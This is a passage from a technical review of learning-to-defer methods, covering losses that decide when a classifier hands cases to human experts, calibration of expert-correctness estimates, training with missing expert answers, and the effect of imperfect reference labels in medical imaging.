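Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to stop the outputs from sharing a total of 1. Their one-vs-all loss treats each output as the answer to its own yes-or-no question: is this class 1, is this class 2, and so on, and will the expert be right? With the logistic loss $\phi(t) = \log(1 + e^{-t})$, which is small when $t$ is large and positive, it is

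$$L_{\text{OvA}} = \phi(g_y) + \sum_{k \ne y} \phi(-g_k) + \phi(-g_\perp) + \mathbb{1}[m = y]\bigl(\phi(g_\perp) - \phi(-g_\perp)\bigr).$$

The part that involves $g_\perp$ is simpler than it looks. If the expert was right, it reduces to $\phi(g_\perp)$, and if she was wrong, to $\phi(-g_\perp)$. That is ordinary logistic regression on whether she was right. Averaged over cases with record $x$, it is smallest when

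$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-g_\perp(x))} = q(x),$$

so the deferral output has become a correctness head, the part of the network that outputs the correctness probability. Its value always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no conversion. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent as well. The price is that the class outputs are separate yes-or-no estimates that need not sum to 1, so the network gives a usable probability for its top answer but not a full distribution over the classes.

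All of Verma and Nalisnick's tests used simulated experts. In one test, on CIFAR-10, the expert was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. A network trained with the softmax loss estimated the expert's probability of being right as above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. The true probability was never above 0.75, so each of those estimates was too high by more than 25 percentage points. The ECEs quoted earlier, 7.58% for the softmax loss and 3.01% for one-vs-all, come from this test, with those estimates capped at 1.

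The softmax loss did much better in another simulation, where the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. Its ECE was 3.32%, against 1.68% for one-vs-all. It probably improved because estimates above 1 are rounded down to 1, which is the correct probability when the expert is perfect. Using $s_\perp(x)$ as the correctness probability without the conversion gave an ECE of 37.15%.

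Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. The simulated expert was a neural network that received patient information as well as the image and was right 74% of the time. They compared the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The distance was 26.72 with the softmax loss and 8.02 with one-vs-all, a large improvement. However, the measure compares whole distributions, so a method could score well while assigning high risks to the wrong lesions.

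Better calibration did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. The one-vs-all systems were about as accurate as the softmax ones, or slightly more accurate, on lesions, hate speech and photographs of galaxies.

### Symmetry is the cause

Verma and Nalisnick blamed softmax for the impossible probabilities. Cao and colleagues showed that the fault is more general. They started from a result in Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. If $\varphi(g, i)$ is any consistent loss for ordinary classification with $K+1$ classes, then

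$$\varphi(g, y) + \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\varphi(g, \perp)$$

is a consistent loss for deferral. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is the version where $\varphi$ is cross-entropy.

Most classification losses are symmetric, which means that the loss stays the same if you relabel the classes and reorder the scores to match. Cao and colleagues proved that any symmetric $\varphi$ leads to an estimate of $q(x)$ with no upper limit. An ordinary class can have any probability up to 1, and symmetry means the deferral option must be able to reach the same values, but any value above 0.5 for deferral corresponds to a correctness probability above 1. This is true even of symmetric losses built from yes-or-no questions instead of softmax. The only way to get valid probabilities from a symmetric loss is to overwrite the impossible values, for instance by rounding them down to 1, which is still far too high for an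 expert who is right three times in four.

Their own loss keeps softmax for the classes and treats deferral differently. The outputs of this asymmetric softmax are

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(g_j)}, \qquad a_\perp = \frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(g_j) - \max_{j \le K} \exp(g_j)}.$$

The class outputs sum to 1 without the deferral output. The denominator of $a_\perp$ contains the deferral score and all the class scores except the highest. Suppose there are three classes and $\exp(g_k)$ is 6, 1 and 1. The top class has probability 6/8 = 0.75, and if $w = \exp(g_\perp)$, the correctness estimate is $w/(w + 2)$. When $w$ is 6, the estimate is also 0.75. Because the denominator leaves out the highest class score, the deferral score is the largest exactly when the expert's estimated probability of being right is higher than the top class's probability.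 An estimate of 0.85 for expert A corresponds to a $w$ of about 11.3, which is above 6, and an estimate of 0.65 for expert B corresponds to about 3.7, which is below 6.

The loss adds cross-entropy for the class to logistic regression on the expert's correctness:

$$L_{\text{asym}} = -\log a_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y] \log a_\perp - \mathbb{1}[m \ne y] \log(1 - a_\perp).$$

The loss is consistent, and at its minimum $a_k = \eta_k(x)$ and $a_\perp = q(x)$. With the perfect expert and the two indistinguishable classes, the ideal outputs are 1/2 for each class and 1 for the probability that the expert is correct.

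Cao and colleagues tested the losses on both real people's answers and simulated ones. ImageNet-16H contains photographs from sixteen categories, distorted at several levels, and people's answers to them. CIFAR-10H has about fifty people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. In the table, "error" is the percentage of final answers, from either the classifier or the expert, that were wrong. All figures are averages over five runs.

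| Dataset | Measure (%) | Softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | Error | 15.08 | 14.17 | 12.59 |
| | Coverage | 26.41 | 21.56 | 39.48 |
| | ECE | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | Error | 10.63 | 10.36 | 7.94 |
| | Coverage | 22.59 | 25.86 | 37.32 |
| | ECE | 18.31 | 8.69 | 7.39 |
| CIFAR-10H | Error | 3.82 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
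| | Coverage | 41.28 | 92.75 | 94.20 |
| | ECE | 6.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays | Error | 10.33 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| | Coverage | 15.46 | 19.47 | 14.24 |
| | ECE | 6.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 |

The softmax loss had the worst calibration on every dataset. On CIFAR-10H, it sent about 587 out of 1,000 images to the expert, while the asymmetric softmax sent 58 and made slightly fewer errors.

The asymmetric softmax has a smaller advantage over one-vs-all. Their ECEs are almost equal on CIFAR-10H and the chest X-rays, and with only five runs, the gap between 11.57% and 8.13% on ImageNet-16H could plausibly be due to chance. Still, the asymmetric softmax had the lowest error on all four datasets. An ECE of 8% is still high for a system that must choose between an expert with a 0.80 chance of being right and a classifier with a 0.75 chance.

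The theorem about symmetry proves that the estimates can exceed 1, but how often they do, and how much harm this causes, depends on the data. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues included a symmetric one-vs-all loss and rounded its estimates above 1 down to 1. At noise level 95, its ECE was 11.68%, practically the same as for Verma and Nalisnick's version, but on the chest X-rays it was 6.73%, compared with 3.98% for theirs.

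### Training together or in two stages

A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, without reference to the expert, and keep it fixed while training a second model to predict from $x$ whether the expert will be right. The system then compares the expert's predicted probability of being right with the classifier's. Raghu and colleagues' system for retinal photographs worked roughly this way. With unlimited data and flexible models, two-stage training also reaches the optimal rule, so joint training can only do better when data or model flexibility is limited.

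A limited classifier can't classify every case well, and joint training allows it to concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag showed this using artificial data from two groups and a simulated expert who was as accurate as possible on one of them. The classifier could only separate the classes with a flat boundary in ten-dimensional space. Over 200 trials, the jointly trained system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the two-stage system (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06).

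Mozannar and Sontag got the 6.39-point gain by modifying the original loss. They multiply the classification term by a number $\alpha$ on the cases that the expert got right, and the gain came from setting $\alpha = 0$, so that the classifier ignored those cases. With $\alpha = 1$, which gives the original loss and is the only value for which the loss is provably consistent, joint training only matched the two-stage system. A consistent loss still trains the classifier to find the most probable class on every case, including those the expert will answer. A classifier with limited capacity may do better if it sacrifices accuracy on some of those cases.

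Joint training also helped when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest, joint training on 2,000 images reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for two-stage training. With the full training set, the average advantage across experts of different ability was about one percentage point. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap on small samples to their method training one network instead of two. If so, a two-stage system could close part of that gap by building the correctness model on features the classifier has already learned.

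Charusaie and colleagues bounded how many more errors two-stage training can make than joint training in the worst case, assuming two possible answers and unlimited data. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension of each family of models, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If the classifier's family has dimension $d_h$, there is some expert and some set of cases for which two-stage training makes at least $1/(d_h + 1)$ more errors per case. For a flat boundary in ten dimensions, $d_h$ is 11, so the error rate can rise by at least 8.3 percentage points. If the deferral rule's family has dimension $d_r$, then for suitably chosen families the increase in error rate is at most $d_r/d_h$. Joint training therefore helps little when the classifier is very flexible and the deferral rule is simple, but if the two are equally complex, the upper bound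 is an uninformative 100%.

Two-stage training makes better use of data. Joint training in its basic form needs the expert's answer on every example, while the first stage of two-stage training, which fits the classifier, can use any case with a reference label. If a hospital has 100,000 labelled scans and its radiologist has read 2,000 of them, the classifier can learn from all 100,000. If another radiologist takes over, the hospital needs to refit only the correctness model. The classifier also stays general, which matters when no expert is on duty, because a classifier that has specialised in the cases one expert tends to get wrong may do badly on the cases she used to take.

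Another reason to leave the classifier unchanged is that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) point out in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) argues that joint methods often overlook the practical constraints of real applications.

Since consistency assumes that the model can represent any function, theorists have also looked for guarantees that hold for limited models. One such guarantee, realizable consistency, covers situations where some model in the chosen family, together with the expert, would make no errors at all. Minimising the loss within that family must then find an error-free solution. The softmax and one-vs-all losses don't have this property. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions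 for Learning to Defer*, proved that an earlier loss has both this property and ordinary consistency:

$$L_{\text{RS}} = -2 \log\bigl(s_y(x) + \mathbb{1}[m = y]\, s_\perp(x)\bigr).$$

When the expert is right, the network can put its weight on the correct class or on deferral, in any proportion. This is good for making decisions, but the outputs no longer determine $q(x)$. If the record makes the true class certain and the expert is sometimes wrong, the loss is smallest when the correct class gets 1 and deferral gets 0, whether the expert is right 90% of the time or 10%. A system that needs $q(x)$ for anything else must estimate it separately. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) aims for the same kind of guarantee with several experts, in both joint and two-stage training.

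### Recent two-stage methods

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that the second stage reduces to an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem if the classifier is fixed, all errors are equally serious and there is only one expert. Suppose that on 1,000 past cases the expert and the classifier were both right on 700 and both wrong on 60. Only the expert was right on another 150, and only the classifier on the remaining 90. The choice between them makes no difference on the first 760 cases, so the deferral model can train on the other 240 to predict which of the two was right.

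This shortcut does not estimate the probability that the expert is right. Let $a$ be the chance that only the expert is right on a case and $b$ the chance that only the classifier is. The model learns $a/(a+b)$, but the gain in accuracy from deferring to the expert is $a - b$. The model's output is 0.75 both for a case with $a = 0.06$ and $b = 0.02$ and for a case with $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.10$, although deferring gains 4 percentage points on the first and 20 on the second. If the gain must exceed 5 percentage points to justify the expert's time, only the second case is worth deferring.

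A model can instead learn the gain directly. Its training target is 1 when only the classifier was right, −1 when only the expert was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of that target over cases with record $x$ is the classifier's probability of being right minus $q(x)$. A department with limited reading time would rank cases by this difference.

Soen and colleagues propose another method, which makes two weighted copies of the training data. In the simplest version, a case has weight 1 in the classifier's copy if the classifier got it right and $e^{-1/\gamma}$ if it got it wrong, where $\gamma$ is a setting called the temperature. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the lower weight is about 0.135. The expert's copy is weighted in the same way, using her results. A small model is then trained to score how likely a case is to have come from the expert's copy rather than the classifier's, and the system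 defers the cases with the highest scores. A department can change the share of cases that go to the expert by moving the cut-off on this score, without retraining anything.

With equal temperatures, however, the score depends on the ratio of the two weights, so it can rank cases differently from the gain in accuracy. For example, the classifier and the expert might have chances of 0.20 and 0.30 of being right on one case, and 0.70 and 0.85 on another. Deferring cases like the second to the expert gains 15 correct answers per 100, compared with 10 for cases like the first, but the method ranks the first higher because the expert's relative advantage is larger. Soen and colleagues therefore need different temperatures for the classifier and the expert to guarantee the best decisions when the expert's time has a cost.

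In their experiments the "expert" was another neural network, usually a larger one, so the results may not carry over to people. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. When the experimenters corrupted the training data or made the expert a specialist, the new method was usually best or second best. Deferring based only on the classifier's confidence did very badly on skin images with a specialist expert. Learning the gain directly was the strongest competitor and did best in two settings, but it failed on tissue images with a specialist, possibly because it overfits.

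### Recent work on joint losses

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reviews the evidence that including a charge for the expert's time in the training loss makes the classifier underfit, even with a single expert. The reason can be worked out from the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which gives each option a weight equal to the highest cost on that case minus the option's own cost. Suppose the charge is 0.05 and the expert is wrong. Deferring costs 1.05, a wrong class costs 1 and the correct class costs 0. The correct class therefore gets a weight of 1.05, and every wrong class gets 0.05. With two classes, this has little effect. With 100 classes, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 4.95, so the loss on that case is smallest when the network puts more than 80% of its total output on wrong answers.

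Researchers proposed two corrections, in 2022 and 2024, one applied after training and the other built into the loss. A system with a valid estimate of $q(x)$ can also avoid the problem by training without the charge and subtracting it only when making a decision, which is another reason to have a separate correctness head.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, take that separation to its conclusion. Their loss for a single expert is

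$$L_{\text{dec}} = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda\bigl(\mathbb{1}[m = y] \log u(x) + \mathbb{1}[m \ne y] \log(1 - u(x))\bigr),$$

where $p_y(x)$ comes from an ordinary softmax over the classes, $u(x)$ is a correctness head with a score of its own, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the head learns relative to the classifier. At the minimum, $u(x) = q(x)$ for any positive $\lambda$.

The formula looks like the asymmetric softmax loss, but in that loss the correctness estimate also depends on the class scores. Suppose the expert was right on a case and the network estimated only a 0.6 probability that she would be. Lowering the score of every class except the top-scoring one raises that estimate, so part of each training step does this, even if the top-scoring class is wrong. With separate scores, the expert's result does not directly affect the class scores. One-vs-all has the same advantage, but its class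 outputs need not sum to 1, so several can be above 0.5 at once, which makes the top one harder to compare with the expert's probability of being right.

The case for this change is weaker with one expert than with many. Montreuil and colleagues measured how strongly the asymmetric softmax ties the class scores to the correctness estimates, and found 0.12 with one expert and 0.48 with seventeen. They also proved that, for one expert and $\lambda$ of at least 0.25, the final system's extra error rate is at most $2\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. Cao and colleagues had already proved a tighter limit for the asymmetric softmax, with $\sqrt{2}$ in place of $2\sqrt{2}$. If the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the limits are about 28 and 14 percentage points, which are too loose to be of much use for a real system.

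Complete separation also removes most of the difference between joint and two-stage training, because the expert's answers can then affect the classifier only through layers it shares with the correctness heads. In their test on CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only what came after it, so fitting the classifier and the correctness heads one after the other should have given much the same result. The test used answers from real annotators, at least five at a time. With the asymmetric softmax, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89.0% with five annotators to 47.0% with twenty. With separate scores, it was about 89% in both cases.

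## Training when expert answers or true labels are missing

The losses in the previous section compare an expert's answer with a reference label, so standard training needs a label and an answer from every expert on every case. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled scans and five radiologists, and a reading takes two minutes. A complete training set would take 50,000 readings, or nearly 1,700 hours. A sixth radiologist would have to spend another 330 hours reading the same scans before the system could send her any cases.

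Two-stage training reduces the problem of missing expert answers because it needs them only for the correctness model. Charusaie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert. When the expert had answered only a small share of the images, two-stage training beat joint training, even when joint training started from a classifier already trained on the other images. But the correctness model still has only those few answers to learn from.

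### Predicting one expert's missing answers

One remedy is to predict the answers that the expert never gave and train on the predictions. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, do this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on all the reference labels and keep its features, the list of numbers by which it represents each image.
2. Train a small network on those features to predict whether the expert will be right. Images without an expert answer help too. In one version, when the network makes a confident prediction for a slightly altered copy of an image, it learns to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy.
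3. Create an artificial answer for each remaining image. If the network predicts that the expert will be right, the artificial answer is the reference label. Otherwise it is a wrong label chosen at random.

Any deferral method can then train on the real and artificial answers together. On CIFAR-100 photographs, grouped into 20 categories for the experiment, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached about 99% of its full-data accuracy with 120 answers from a simulated expert, six per category, instead of 40,000. With a real radiologist's readings of chest X-rays for one finding, 12 answers were enough to reach about 99% of full-data accuracy.

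The radiologist result is little evidence that the small network learned which X-rays this radiologist gets wrong. Hemmer and colleagues scored the network on how well it picked out the X-rays that the radiologist read correctly, using a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 92.3 out of 100 after eight real answers and 92.0 after 500, but a network that always predicted "right" would score about 92 for a radiologist who is right on 90% of X-rays. With all three deferral methods tested, the artificial answers also made accuracy less even across age groups, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

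The third step also distorts the correctness probability. Suppose the small network gives the expert a 0.7 chance of being right on each of 100 similar cases. All 100 artificial answers will be right, so a correctness head trained on them will learn a value near 1. If the classifier's top answer has probability 0.8, the system will now defer cases it should keep. Drawing each artificial answer at random, right with probability 0.7, would avoid this. A two-stage system can skip the step altogether and use the small network's probability as $q(x)$. (*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, from 2025, extends artificial answers to a whole population of experts.)

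### Treating missing answers as hidden variables

The deferral system can't correct artificial answers once they are in the training set. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, instead infer the missing answers during training with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to those estimates.

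Their model has a classifier, a network for each expert that predicts her answers, and a gate. The gate gives each decision-maker $j$, meaning an expert or the classifier, a probability $g_j(x)$ of taking the case. The hidden quantities are the missing answers and the choice of decision-maker. In slightly simplified form, the first half of each round estimates how strongly the case should count as belonging to $j$:

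$$w_j \propto g_j(x)\, P(M_j = y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the reference label and $M_j$ is the decision-maker's answer. If an expert answered the case, the second factor is close to 1 when she was right and close to 0 when she was wrong. If she didn't, her network supplies the probability.

Suppose the gate starts at 0.4 for expert A, 0.3 for expert B and 0.3 for the classifier. A read the scan and was wrong. B never read it, but her network gives the reference label a probability of 0.8, and the classifier gives it 0.6. Multiplying each starting weight by the matching probability gives about 0, 0.24 and 0.18, which rescale to weights of 0, 0.57 and 0.43. The second half of the round trains the gate towards those weights, and trains the experts' networks on their real answers and the current estimates of the missing ones.

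The gate's values sum to 1, like the softmax outputs, so they are not correctness probabilities. Two experts who are both certain to be right might get 0.5 each. A system that needs $q_e(x)$ would have to calculate it from the expert's own network.

Nguyen and colleagues compared EM with training on artificial answers and with a naive method that considers only the experts who answered each case. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage. For artificial answers, it shows the better of two versions.

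| Dataset and experts | Answers missing | Naive | Artificial answers | EM | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated | 30% | 72.80 | 67.39 | 73.33 | 75.38 |
| | 70% | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 | 75.38 |
| Chest X-rays, 1 radiologist | 20% | 91.79 | 92.26 | 93.40 | – |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists | 30% | 87.48 | 86.90 | 90.50 | 89.49 |
| | 70% | 87.09 | 87.11 | 88.41 | 89.49 |
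| Mouse bone, 8 annotators | 30% | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.48 | 79.58 |
| | 70% | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 | 79.58 |

EM did best in every comparison with missing answers, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The results don't include any measure of variation between runs. The artificial-answer versions also seem to leave out Hemmer and colleagues' first step, which had helped a lot when answers were few. On the mouse bone images, every method also did better with missing answers than with complete ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a system with complete data learned to rely on the annotator who was most accurate on the training images, but that annotator was less accurate on the test images.

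The experimenters also deleted answers at random, but in a hospital the missing answers may follow a pattern. A general radiologist's record might contain mostly routine scans because the difficult ones went to specialists. Her network would then have to estimate her performance on difficult scans from her answers on easy ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar gap, in which a running system receives true labels only for the cases it defers.

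EM also needs a separate network for each expert. Training with eight annotators took 12.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 4.4 hours for the naive method, so a hospital with hundreds of doctors would need a lot of computing time to use it.

### Sharing the work

Without any limit, the gate tends to send most deferred cases to the most accurate expert. Overloading her may make her less accurate: Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. They therefore set a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ on each decision-maker's share of the $N$ training cases:

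$$l_j \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_{ij} \le u_j.$$

Here $\tilde w_{ij}$ is the adjusted weight of decision-maker $j$ on case $i$. Between the two halves of each round, the algorithm finds the weights closest to the original ones that meet the limits. To do this, it multiplies each decision-maker's weights by the same factor on every case, then rescales the weights on each case to sum to 1.

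Suppose expert A has weights of 0.9 and 0.6 on two cases, expert B has 0.1 and 0.4, and each should get half the work. Multiplying A's weights by about 0.27 and rescaling gives her 0.71 on the first case, where her advantage is larger, and 0.29 on the second. The classifier's share of cases, called coverage, is also limited, so the same method sets it. The alternative of penalizing missed coverage targets in the loss was very hard to tune. With a target of 20% on CIFAR-100, one penalty weight led to 0% coverage and another to 100%.

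With two pathologists and a target coverage of 50%, sharing the work more evenly lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 89.7%. The unbalanced system sent the pathologists 31% and 15% of the images, and the balanced system sent them 25% and 20%. On the mouse bone images, balancing improved accuracy because it stopped the gate from relying on one annotator.

The limits apply to small batches of training cases, and the batch size affected the results. On the colon images with 30% of answers missing, EM scored 90.50 with batches of 100 but only 87.60 with batches of 20, barely above the naive method's 87.48.

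### Buying the most useful answers

A hospital that can choose which scans its radiologists read for training can pick the ones whose answers will teach the system most. Charusaie and colleagues proposed an early scheme for doing this with one expert. It keeps every model of her errors that fits her answers so far, and asks her only about cases where those models' predictions differ. In theory, cutting the final error rate tenfold then adds a roughly fixed number of answers, whereas with randomly chosen cases it multiplies the number needed by about 100. But the proof assumes that the record $x$ fully determines whether she is right, so that $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, which is false for an expert who is right on 85 of 100 identical-looking cases.

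DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, extend the idea to several experts. Their main algorithm fixes the classifier, counts it as one of the $n$ experts, and trains a router that picks an expert for each case. It starts with a large set of candidate routers. For each labelled case, it does the following:

1. Pick one expert $e$ at random, each with probability $1/n$.
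2. Buy her answer with probability
$$b_e(x) = \max_{r,\,r'} \bigl[\ell(r, x, e) - \ell(r', x, e)\bigr],$$
where $r$ and $r'$ are any two surviving routers and $\ell(r, x, e)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the loss of router $r$ if $e$ is right. It is small when the router favours $e$.
3. Give each bought answer a weight of $n/b_e(x)$.
4. Discard any router whose weighted average loss is too far above the lowest.

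With four experts and a disagreement of 0.2, the algorithm has a $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ chance of requesting a particular expert's answer. It gives each answer it receives a weight of 20 to make up for the 19 times in 20 that it doesn't request that answer, which keeps the estimated losses unbiased.

DeSalvo and colleagues prove two bounds. After $T$ cases, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen router's expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

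$$2(n+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\log\frac{2T(T-1)|R|^2}{\delta}},$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidate routers. With two experts, 2,048 routers and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 1.04 after 10,000 cases. Since the loss can't exceed 1, this promises nothing. After a million cases the limit is 0.12.

The other bound limits the number of expert answers requested. If some candidate router has zero loss, this bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of cases only about doubles it. A sharper proof makes the growth logarithmic. If even the best router has some loss, the bound includes a term proportional to $T$, and the method may avoid far fewer requests. The proof also requires at least one expert to be right on every case.

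In tests on ten datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of a system that requested every expert answer. It requested about 35–40% of the answers on datasets with two classes and under 30% on those with more. All the experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the others, so at least one expert was always right. Most of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case. With two experts, that limits requests to 50% of the answers even without the disagreement rule. The tests didn't compare the algorithm with a system that requested one answer per case at random, so we can't tell how much the targeting helps.

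### When the reference label is wrong

All three remedies assume the reference label is correct, but these labels often come from people. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites medical research in which experts disagreed on up to 25% of labels.

Suppose there are two possible answers, an expert is right 90% of the time, and the reference label is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

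$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

The expert appears 86% accurate. If we know the reference label's accuracy $r$, we can recover hers from the apparent accuracy $a$:

$$q = \frac{a + r - 1}{2r - 1} = \frac{0.86 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90} = 0.90.$$

Independent errors do little harm to the basic deferral decision, because they lower the classifier's measured accuracy too. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would appear 77% accurate, so the expert's lead would shrink only from 10 points to 9. A system that subtracts a penalty for using her time could still make a different choice if the penalty is close to her lead.

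But estimates for a rare class can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and the expert and the reference label are each as accurate as before on both sick and healthy patients. The reference label marks 95 of the cancers, plus 495 healthy patients. The expert flags about 135 of those 590 people, so a confusion matrix built from these labels would show her finding 23% of cancers when she really finds 90%.

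### Shared errors and experts on the panel

An expert appears more accurate than she is when she and the reference label make the same errors. If she is wrong on 10% of cases, including the 5% where the label is wrong, she disagrees with the label on only 5% of cases and appears 95% accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96% because its errors correlate with those of the reference test.

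Errors in the reference label bias the comparison between expert and classifier most when only one of them shares those errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports this from simulations of pairs of medical tests, where bias in the difference between two tests was otherwise fairly small. A classifier trained on a panel's labels can easily learn the panel's mistakes. If it is right 88% of the time and shares all of the reference label's errors, it appears 93% accurate. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the label's, appears only 86% accurate, so the system keeps cases it should send to her.

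An expert who sits on the reference panel has an advantage when she is scored against its labels. Suppose three doctors judge yes-or-no cases, are each right 80% of the time, make independent errors and set the reference label by majority vote. Each doctor matches the label whenever at least one colleague agrees with her, which happens in 84% of cases. A fourth doctor who is equally accurate but not on the panel matches it in only 74%.

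This affects the results from real experts described above. For the colon images, the reference label was the majority vote of the three pathologists, who scored 91%, 87% and 99% against it. The third pathologist scored 99% because at least one colleague almost always agreed with them, but they could still be wrong more than 1% of the time. The mouse bone labels also came from a majority vote of annotators, and the radiologists who read the chest X-rays individually also helped settle the reference labels. Deferral to these experts therefore probably looks more accurate than it is.

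Leaving an expert's own vote out of the reference label removes this advantage, but the label can still contain errors she shares with colleagues because they trained together or saw the same poor image. Statistical corrections don't reliably solve this problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the correction methods it tested performed poorly when the errors were dependent.

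### Biopsy, follow-up or a panel vote

A biopsy is the most direct check on many diagnoses, but doctors usually do one only when they suspect disease. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer and a radiologist flags 80 of them. If only flagged patients have biopsies, her 20 misses are missing from the data, and she appears to find every cancer. The biopsies can't be used to measure how often she is right when she calls a scan clear.

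Follow-up can reveal some of those misses, because a patient whose scan was called clear may receive a cancer diagnosis later. In an analysis of colorectal cancer testing, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* assumes that every recorded diagnosis is correct but that the records miss some cancers. Follow-up also can't always show whether a cancer found two years later was visible on the scan. And the labels arrive late, so they describe how well the radiologist read scans two years ago.

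A panel can label every case immediately, but its members may all miss a disease that the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image or had an unclear origin. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions found by examining the tissue, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%.

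The choice of reference can greatly change measured accuracy. One commercial system found 92.3% of lesions when judged against a consensus reading of the same images, but 47.9% when judged against three-dimensional scans read blind. Differences between the patients may explain part of that gap. Judging a dentist against a panel that read the same X-rays would also inflate her score, because every lesion that she and the panel both missed would count as a correct answer.

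## Predicting a new expert's accuracy from a few past answers

The methods described so far build a separate model of each expert from her answers, whether a single count, a confusion matrix or a trained network. When an unfamiliar radiologist covers a night shift, the hospital has no model of her, and she can't label a whole training set before she starts. The alternative is to train one model on many experts and then give it a small sample of each new expert's past answers.

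Researchers call this sample a context set. For expert $e$ it contains $B$ cases, each with its reference label and her answer:

$$C_e = \{(x_b, y_b, m_b)\}_{b=1}^{B}.$$

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, suggest that a doctor could provide a sample of her answers by diagnosing some old cases as a warm-up before her shift. At two minutes each, fifty cases would take her an hour and 40 minutes.

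### One model for many experts

The deferral rule stays the same, but a network now estimates $q_e(x)$ from both the case and the context set. The same network therefore gives different estimates for different people and doesn't need retraining when the staff changes.

This works only if experts have something in common. Tailor and colleagues assume that experts all come from one population, such as radiologists with similar training, and that the training data contain a random sample of them. The network learns from those people how a pattern of past answers relates to accuracy on new cases. Machine learning researchers call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to adapt to each new person. The assumption also rules out experts who change after training, a problem Mou and colleagues later addressed.

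The obvious alternative is to model the average expert, regardless of who is on duty. Each training case then has a single target, the share of experts who got it right. Tailor and colleagues used a small artificial problem to show how this fails. Two of its three clusters of cases contained only one class each, and the third was an even mixture of two classes that the classifier could not tell apart. The three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time on every kind of case.

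The average of those accuracies is about 59%, and the classifier is right on half of the mixed cluster. A system with a perfect model of the average expert would therefore defer the whole cluster to any expert. With the worst expert, it would get 1 case in 100 right instead of 50. The average-expert system that Tailor and colleagues trained used the same boundary for everyone, so it deferred too much to the worst expert and too little to the best. Their own system, L2D-Pop, which used context sets of 60 answers, never deferred to the worst expert and deferred the whole mixed cluster to the best. Because each expert's accuracy was the same across all cases, counting right answers would have been enough to tell the experts apart. Context sets are more useful when experts have different strengths.

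### How L2D-Pop uses the context set

L2D-Pop has to turn a context set of any size, in any order, into a fixed list of numbers that describes the expert. A small network $\gamma$ converts each past answer into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists:

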